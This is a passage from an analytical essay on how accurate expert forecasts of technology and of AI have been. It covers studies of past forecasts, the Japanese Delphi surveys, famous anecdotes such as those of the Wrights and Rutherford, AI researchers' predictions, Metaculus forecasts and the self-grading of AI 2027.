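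The test is weaker than it looks, because there are at most 65 people in the data and a few of them gave extremely late dates. Suppose that everyone did expect a wait one year shorter for each year of age, but that their answers also varied for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 50 years. If the standard deviation of their ages was 13 years, the correlation would be

−13 ÷ √(13² + 50²) ≈ −0.25.

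With a sample of 65, a measured correlation of −0.017 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.27 to 0.23. So the data count against the law but don't rule out that many people were influenced by how long they hoped to live.

Someone who says "seventy years" has a different advantage. He won't be around to hear that he was wrong.

### A bad motive does not make a date wrong

Even if one of the panellists at that conference had said "seventy years" purely to please his colleagues, AGI might still take seventy years. His motive would be a reason to ignore his statement as evidence, but not to believe the opposite. The same goes for an executive who says "two years" to raise money.

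It is usually more productive to examine a forecaster's reasons than their motives. We can check whether AI systems still struggle to apply what they learned on one problem to another without knowing why Constantin was sceptical. They have become much better at it since 2017, which weakens her case whether or not she only wanted to sound sober.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone who says AGI is fifty years away may be right, and his essay gives no date. He thinks people can rarely predict the timing of such a development with confidence more than a year or two ahead, which would count against a confident date of 2030 as well as one of 2096.

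## How accurate have experts been about when other technologies would arrive?

Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict a technology's timing more than a year or two ahead. This view can be tested, because experts have been predicting the arrival dates of inventions for more than a century. Several researchers have collected old forecasts and compared them with what happened. Experts were fairly good at predicting which technologies would arrive, but much worse at predicting when. Few of the forecasts were for more than 25 years ahead, and none of the main studies includes one for seventy years ahead.

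### Lists of things to expect

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight judges from science and industry graded each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its grades averaged 2 or better. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy. The forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and the business use of computers scored very well, and the forecast of human hibernation scored very badly.

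Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected to do far better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. The book also has a shorter list of "less likely" possibilities, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so anything on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. This makes it harder to read their wording as a loose claim that most of the list was fairly likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

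About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and anyone could extend the trend. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone extending past trends from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines. Electronics was the one large area where they would have underestimated it.

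Military forecasts from the 1990s did better overall. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A prediction counted as entirely true if some country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

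Both studies scored predictions by whether something had happened by a certain year, which limits the errors they could find. Kahn and Wiener's prediction that a technology would arrive by 2000 counted as a success whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999. Nearly every failure was therefore a technology expected too early. A few of the military predictions were instead that something would *not* exist by 2020, such as laser weapons on vehicles and aircraft. Neither study counted technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted, though Kott and Perconti think such failures are just as serious.

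### How close to the year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. If a forecaster in year *m* predicted an event for year *f*, and it happened in year *a*, the forecast was a success only if

|*a* − *f*| ≤ 0.3 × (*f* − *m*).

A prediction counted as a success if its error was at most 30% of the predicted wait. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. A seventy-year prediction made in 2026 would succeed if the event came between 2075 and 2117.

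Only 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of those eleven or more years ahead, even though longer-range forecasts were allowed a larger margin of error. Fye and colleagues excluded the rare forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

The 14% doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.76 for military technology, because the two scoring rules can give opposite results for the same forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score that forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would allow an error of about seven years on a 24-year wait, so they would score it as a failure because the drone appeared before 2013. The stricter rule is more relevant to a claim that AI is seventy years away, because the claim is about how long the wait will be.

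Forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, as Fye and colleagues also found. So a reader who knows that a long-range date is probably wrong still can't tell whether it is too early or too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but the data didn't show why.

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the predicted date was had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a longer report from the same project, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to the article, methods based on measured trends predicted timing better than methods based on opinion. That counts against any date based only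 on an expert's impression, including a very early date.

### The Delphi method and Japan's surveys

The largest collection of expert forecasts that give dates comes from Japan, where the government has run surveys about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, which combines experts' opinions without a meeting (Rowe and Wright, 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*). Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, which should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again and can revise their estimates. After two or more rounds, the organisers take the average of the final answers as the group's judgement.

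In the Japanese surveys, experts estimate when several hundred developments, or "topics", will happen over the next thirty years, and the median answer becomes the predicted year. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that when panels of experts reviewed the first five surveys, they found that around 70% of the topics had come true at least partly.

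Most of the 70% consists of partial successes. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly two decades after each survey:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
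| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean the experts got worse. Later surveys asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, which is harder to judge than whether someone has invented it, and judges often chose "partly". The judges were also sometimes generous. By the end of 2009 they rated it partly true that scientists had explained how thinking relates to the activity of neurons, and that human efforts had helped to balance the Earth's heat budget.

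The 70% also doesn't measure timing. Yokoo explains that the panels didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had come true. So a topic predicted for 1985 that came true in 2005 counts as realised. The surveys therefore mainly show that Japanese experts were good at picking developments that would happen eventually. The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) similarly found that about 70% of 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys had come true at least partly.

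The repeated rounds make experts agree more. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that a second round moved the middle date for about a fifth of the topics, usually making it two or three years later, and narrowed the range of answers for about half. Nobody yet knew which answers were right, so the greater agreement may not have made the forecasts more accurate.

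In the sixth survey, the experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Soon after they answered, in February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, who was already seven months old. Yokoo treats this as a typical weakness of the method, because a middle answer hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

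Other predicted dates kept getting later. In 1977, the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The 1982 survey included the question in two fields, and the predicted dates were 1999 and 2003. By 1992, they were 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected doctors to be using such a drug generally by 2032. In the fifteen years from 1977 to 1992, the prediction moved fourteen years later, even going by the earlier of the two 1992 dates. Experts who say "fifteen years" about a problem like this probably mean that it looks hard but solvable, so the number shouldn't be taken literally.

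### When experts said it would take a long time

Most of these studies test predictions that something *will* arrive. Researchers have tested far fewer predictions that something won't arrive for a long time.

The Japanese surveys contain some, because experts gave many topics dates later than the eventual check. Of these, the panels found that 20 to 30% had already come true, at least partly. This may look like evidence that experts are too pessimistic, but some early arrivals are normal. Suppose a topic in the 1992 survey had even odds of coming true by 2015, 23 years later, with the same chance in each year. The chance that it had come true by 2009 would be

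1 − 0.5^(17/23) ≈ 40%.

If the yearly chance started at zero and rose steadily, the figure would be about 32%. The experts gave years rather than probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but 20 to 30% is no higher than you would expect from good forecasts.

In the life sciences, by contrast, experts in 1992 put 46 topics later than 2010, and by the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them (63%) had at least partly come true. In energy and in space, where the experts also expected long waits, only one or two topics had come true early. Yokoo thinks that forecasters in biology may be prone to the "simple, stereotyped thinking" that anything with a distant goal must take a long time. That is plausible, but the evidence depends on generous judging. The panels marked all thirteen of the 1992 topics that arrived more than five years early as only partly realised.

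In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

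*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers a longer period. Fewer than half of the predictions that Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true when Wise checked. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help. Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better or worse than predictions of change. That result gives little support to the common view that "nothing much will happen" is the safe guess and that anyone who predicts a change must provide the evidence, at least for technology in a period of rapid change.

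### Which way the errors run

The direction of error differs between fields. Most innovations in *The Year 2000* outside computing and communication failed to arrive on time. Forecasts about transport and energy also had low success rates in the Japanese surveys. These technologies often need expensive equipment, public money and permission to build, any of which can delay them after the scientific problem is solved. The Japanese panels often gave cost as a reason for failure in these two fields.

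Specialists also tend to be optimistic about their own subject. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* examined Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. People who rated themselves as top experts on a topic leaned towards optimism, because they were involved in it and underestimated how hard it would be to put the technology into practice. A lecture from TU Delft (2010) gives nuclear fusion as an example and mentions self-selection as a cause, since a physicist who thinks fusion is hopeless will probably work on something else.

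Yudkowsky argues that researchers think AGI is far off because their own work feels hard. Fusion is a problem for this explanation, since fusion researchers also struggle with hard problems every day and it hasn't made them pessimistic. AI researchers could be different, but one would need to explain why.

Cost forecasts, by contrast, are sometimes too pessimistic. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Forecasts by experts and forecasts based on statistical trends both underestimated how much almost all of the technologies would improve, but those based on trends were closer. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) add in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts' ranges for future cost or performance are often much too narrow.

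Experts have erred in both directions, so a single correction can't fix all their dates. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that in American manufacturing alone, the technologies for linking up factories in the 1980s fell short of forecasters' expectations, while internet adoption in the 1990s far exceeded them. AI is software, which suggests comparing it with computing, but it also depends on power stations and chip factories, and full automation of labour would require robots as well.

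### Why there is no longer record

Kott and Perconti could name perhaps two earlier publications that had checked technology forecasts more than 25 years ahead: the study of Kahn and Wiener's list and the study of mental health care. The Japanese surveys ask only about the next thirty years, and according to the Institute for Future Engineering, just 2.5% of the topics in the first five surveys fell into the most distant group. Scoring a seventy-year forecast today would require a precise prediction from 1956 or earlier.

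Muehlhauser looked for such evidence again in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He counted anything at least ten years ahead as long-range, and still couldn't learn much. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions came true half the time did well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each 90%. Often there is also nothing to compare the results with, so we can't tell how hard the predictions were.

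This last problem affects the most pessimistic result, Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing. He commissioned a follow-up study that concentrated on long-range forecasts, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it either.

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these faults, but most of their questions concern the next few months. In one large tournament, ordinary participants' forecasts were about as accurate as chance when made a little over a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were roughly as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Open Philanthropy says this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. That may be so, but one year is a very short period from which to extrapolate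 to seventy.

### "Men would not fly for fifty years"

Because there is so little systematic evidence, people who argue about distant forecasts usually cite famous mistakes. The best known is Wilbur Wright's. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since.

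In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the Wright brothers, which Orville approved, Wilbur says in 1901 that men will not fly within a thousand years. Both this version and the fifty-year one are recollections from years afterwards. The brothers were on their way home from a disappointing summer at Kitty Hawk, where their glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. Wilbur was probably expressing discouragement rather than giving an estimate. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and resumed work, which suggests he was not sure that flight was fifty years away.

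The story is therefore weak evidence about considered forecasts, because Wilbur's remark doesn't seem to have been one.

*The New York Times* joked about a much longer wait in an editorial of 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River. It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in one to ten million years, a figure based on how long birds might have taken to evolve wings. The Wrights flew 69 days later. A journalist wrote the editorial to make fun of an expensive failure, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of experts.

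Simon Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers, argued in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 that carrying even one man through the air at will would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. His argument has the same form as the claim that AGI needs a discovery nobody has made yet. He was wrong because better design, a light petrol engine and a way of controlling the machine were enough.

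Langley was also an expert, and he launched his machine in October 1903 because he expected it to fly. A historian could therefore use its failure to show that experts are too optimistic.

### "Moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a lecture in Leicester on splitting atoms. *The Times* reported the next day that he had said splitting atoms was a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture and soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others.

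Rutherford gave no date. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. He was right that these used more energy than they produced, but wrong to conclude that nothing would come of the field. Nuclear power came from a different process, the fission of uranium by neutrons, which nobody identified until the winter of 1938–39. The first controlled chain reaction followed in December 1942, and a reactor first generated usable electricity in 1951, 18 years after the lecture.

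Enrico Fermi led the team that produced the first nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that such a reaction was impossible in uranium. The story comes from Szilard's memoirs, which describe a conversation early that year in which Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons, and that a chain reaction could then perhaps be made. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent.

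Fermi gave a probability, not a date, before anyone in the conversation knew whether fission released enough neutrons. Experiments in the following weeks, including some of his own, showed that fission does release neutrons. A 10% estimate isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens, since one in ten such events should happen. Showing that Fermi was badly calibrated would require many more of his estimates.

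Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. But Yudkowsky admits that he didn't keep the citation, so the remark can't count as evidence.

Fermi's 10% estimate is less useful than Rabi's reply that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means that people may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could therefore have disagreed about what to do even if both had accepted the 10% estimate.

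### Fusion

Experts have been just as wrong in the other direction about nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that within two decades someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". In January 1958, British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion by heating gas to a very high temperature, but they withdrew the claim a few months later.

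It is hard to say how wrong Bhabha was, because the answer depends on the milestone. Experimental reactors have produced controlled fusion for decades, though they used more energy than they released. In December 2022, 67 years after his speech, a laser experiment in California released more energy from a fuel pellet than the laser beams had delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the beams carried. No fusion power station supplies the public with electricity yet, so for that milestone even a 1955 forecast of seventy years would have been too short.

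Some fusion forecasts also came with conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. A 1976 US government plan set out several possible programmes with different budgets. The most expensive led to a demonstration reactor by about 1990, while the cheapest might never have led to one. The government then spent less than the early dates required, so missing them doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, though it might have been wrong even with the full budget.

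Funding is one reason to be careful about comparing fusion with AI. AI companies have far more to spend than fusion developers, and they can sell each improvement, while a fusion reactor has no electricity to sell until it produces more than it uses.

### Why either list is easy to compile

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an online essay, agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are much too optimistic, noting that people don't live in underwater cities or commute by helicopter. It also lists technologies, including mobile phones, whose success surprised even some of their inventors. There are enough technologies to choose from that anyone can find examples to argue that forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

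Suppose that experts have made 10,000 forecasts of when various inventions would arrive, and that 4% gave dates decades too early and 1% gave dates decades too late. A writer who wanted to show that experts are always too pessimistic would still have 100 examples to choose from. If the proportions were reversed, he would have 400, but readers who saw only his best five would not notice the difference. The cases people hear about are not a fair sample of experts' forecasts (a selection effect), so they are almost no evidence of which way experts usually err.

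The choice of technologies can decide whether experts look too pessimistic or too optimistic. Everyone who said an invention would never exist was wrong if the list includes only inventions that now exist, and everyone who said one would have arrived by now was wrong if it includes only those people are still waiting for. Newcomb's doubts about aeroplanes would count as an error on the first list, and Bhabha's optimism about fusion would count as one on the second.

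Errors are also easier to notice when a technology arrives sooner than predicted than when it arrives later. The Wrights' first flight happened on a known date, so a newspaper can count the days between the Times editorial and the flight. When Bhabha's deadline for fusion passed in 1975, no event marked the error, and people could still say that the problem needed more time. An expert who correctly says that something won't happen for decades is also very unlikely to become famous for it, because it takes decades to confirm the prediction and no event draws attention to it.

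These stories tend to become more striking as people retell them. Wilbur's estimate of fifty years became a thousand in another account, and many people quote the editorial's joke as if it were a prediction. A fair test has to take a list of forecasts written before the results were known and score all of them, as Albright's judges did with Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts.

The anecdotes do refute the claim that the leading people in a field would surely know if a breakthrough were close. Wilbur Wright didn't know two years before he helped invent the airplane. But to estimate how often that happens, we would also need to count the discouraged inventors who said "fifty years" and were right, and nobody collects their remarks.

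## How have forecasts about AI itself turned out?

Forecasts about AI have been both too early and too late, though mostly about different things. By the usual definitions of human-level AI, every predicted arrival date that has passed was too early. Forecasts for particular feats, such as beating the best Go players or solving olympiad problems, have often been too late, especially in the last ten years. But when someone scored a full list of such forecasts, the errors were much smaller than the famous examples suggest.

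### What the founders predicted

In the best-known early forecast, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original for Open Philanthropy and found that Simon still expected people to have jobs in 1980, doing rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and providing services face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better, which Simon didn't predict. But he did predict that machines would be technically capable of any work by 1980, and they weren't.

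In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His prediction in the same talk that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future" is harder to score, because the phrase could mean almost any date.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, giving ranges and conditions, but his ranges were much too narrow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved fifteen years later in eleven years,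 and both ranges have now passed.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which he predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. That quotation is too unreliable to count as a forecast. Minsky denied saying it, and Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that the journalist had described things he never saw. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

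Minsky later said that he had really agreed with John McCarthy, who named the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it has held up better than most of his colleagues' dates.

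### How typical they were

Muehlhauser's review doesn't support the common claim that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that most early publications gave no dates. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The MIRI collection contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the top of that boom, to warn one another against promising too much.

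Some people at the time made good sceptical forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating networks of nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he didn't expect much from it for a decade or two. His reasons were that the networks of his day had a few thousand cells while the brain has billions, and that nobody knew how to connect that many. Neural networks began to dominate AI around 2012, almost fifty years later. In the same article, Shannon expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which guides a search by rules of thumb. That forecast was at best half right.

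The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and many AI researchers dismissed him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the researchers, but after reading the original critique, he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Both men were sceptical about particular techniques, but neither showed that human-level AI was a given number of years away.

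In a 1972 survey that Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The 20-year mark was 1992 and the 50-year mark was 2022. Unless the first version of ChatGPT counts as human-level, the first two groups were wrong and the last has been right so far.

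This is the best result on record for people who expected a long wait for human-level AI, and they were the largest of the three groups. It is limited evidence for a wait of seventy years, because the survey didn't ask how confident people were, and "more than 50" covers 51 years as well as never. A forecast of seventy years could not be confirmed before 2042.

### Cars, radiologists and code

More recent optimists have usually predicted that AI would take over a particular job. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. Two forecasts from 2016 did not come true. Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a large ride-hailing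 service by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

People have also underestimated progress in self-driving cars. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane said it was hard to imagine writing rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, with people on board who could take over. Either side can cite driving as an example, because cars that could drive themselves in some places arrived sooner than sceptics expected, while a car that can drive itself anywhere is taking longer than enthusiasts expected.

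Hinton's remark about radiologists is also often oversimplified. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Ten years later, AI has matched radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer in X-rays, but hospitals have kept hiring them. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been thinking only of reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of his forecast about images, but it doesn't justify his advice about training, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures.

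The dispute over Amodei's forecast is about which code counts. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September at the latest, but he didn't specify whose code. If he meant all code worldwide, the forecast was clearly false by September. In October 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Outsiders couldn't check this, and the answer depends on whether one includes test scripts and code that programmers throw away the same day.

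Amodei's forecast could also come true without much changing, because writing 90% of the code is not the same as doing 90% of a programmer's job. Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of her day typing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading other people's work and finding faults. Handing over 90% of the typing would save her at most 18% of her time (0.2 × 0.9), and less if she has to check the code.

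### Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

The clearest case of a very long forecast that failed is about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, maybe even longer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016.

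Hut didn't work on AI, and people who did were closer. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed that a program would need ten more years to beat a top player. It took less than two. Even a specialist overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Simon's error about chess was roughly as large, but he underestimated the wait.

The 2022 forecasting tournament is better evidence than either, because the participants gave probabilities on questions chosen in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters and specialists in several subjects, and one question was whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the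 six problems, which was enough for gold.

An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, so one question can't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. But across this question and three others about AI test scores, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the results probably amount to one large surprise rather than four. Still, the specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters, who had the better general record.

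People who followed AI closely also underestimated its progress. An online survey that opened on 30 November 2024 asked people to predict the best AI score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. It had 421 respondents, many of whom heard about it through AI researchers and forecasters. The record when the survey opened was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored roughly 24%, which was already higher than the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who had responded by then.

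That result needs some caution because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI, which created the test, tried it. One of the less dramatic questions in the same survey was about a test of using ordinary computer programs. The best systems had covered about half the distance to the median forecast by April, a third of the way through the year.

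### A whole list, scored

These examples are all memorable because somebody was badly wrong, so a fairer test is the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave dates for 32 narrow milestones as well as for HLMI. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones six and a half years later. Each date was for when a leading laboratory could achieve the milestone within a year if it tried, so he counted a milestone as due if its date was at most five and a half years after the survey. The table divides his results by whether the median date had passed, and the last column uses his rough estimates of the probabilities.

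| Median date | Milestones | Met by February 2023 | Number the forecasts implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5.5 years | 8 | 4 | about 5 |
| Later | 24 | 6 | about 4 |
| All | 32 | 10 | about 9 |

Four of the eight milestones whose median dates had passed had arrived, as expected if the medians are right. Another six came early, all with medians of ten years, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as a person, and making a video from a photograph. The four overdue milestones were winning at the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games from twenty minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as a person. Progress had been faster than researchers expected with text and code, and slower with games and robots.

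Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or closer by the same factor, so their forecasts weren't strongly biased towards dates that were too early or too late.

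A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, though. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, so giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody could have known the 31% in advance, and Levermore rounded most of the probabilities down, which hurt the researchers' score. But the result is better evidence that the researchers judged the overall pace well than that they knew which milestones would come first.

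Nine more of the milestones had ten-year medians that ended in 2026, so a new scoring would be better evidence than the old one. It would probably show larger errors in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was 35 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for American undergraduates, and 50 years for it to produce theorems fit for the top journals without help. Claude has since helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI has very probably reached the first milestone, about 25 years early. Whether it has reached the second depends on how much the mathematician contributed to the proof.

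The 2023 survey's forecast that AI would take 27 years to solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems looks wrong in the same way, since AI seems to have taken about three.

Levermore warns that accuracy over five years may not carry over to the longer dates in the same survey. This is a particular concern for HLMI, which requires every task at once, while the milestones are small and well defined, and a researcher can often see the next step towards one. The researchers' answers about HLMI also changed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

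### The Metaculus date

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI from 2049 in 2021 to 2033 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10. The median moved to about 2031 around the start of 2025 and was back to about 2033 by the end of that year.

The series shows that the forecasters of 2023 disagreed with those of 2021. People often cite it to show that forecasters used to be far too pessimistic. That may turn out to be true, but the series can't show it because nobody knows yet which date is right, and the later group could have overreacted to ChatGPT.

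If the forecasters of 2021 had taken account of everything they could know, later news should have been about as likely to move the date earlier as later. Surprising news could explain the twelve-year revision in 2022. A second revision in the same direction a year later suggests that the forecasters were slow to accept what they had seen, although two revisions are too few to be sure. The small move back in 2025 is what we would expect if the group had caught up with the evidence.

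The question also has a peculiar definition, which requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on examinations and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The last requirement could delay the date by years if robotic hands improve slowly, however quickly the rest of AI advances.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes many specific predictions leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since graded their own scenario, which few forecasters do. They estimate how fast each quantity has changed compared with the scenario, so 100% means exactly on schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in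 July after getting more data.

The number depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after dropping some older predictions. They thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate, but the section on the middle of the year less so, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged its companies' AI projects. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

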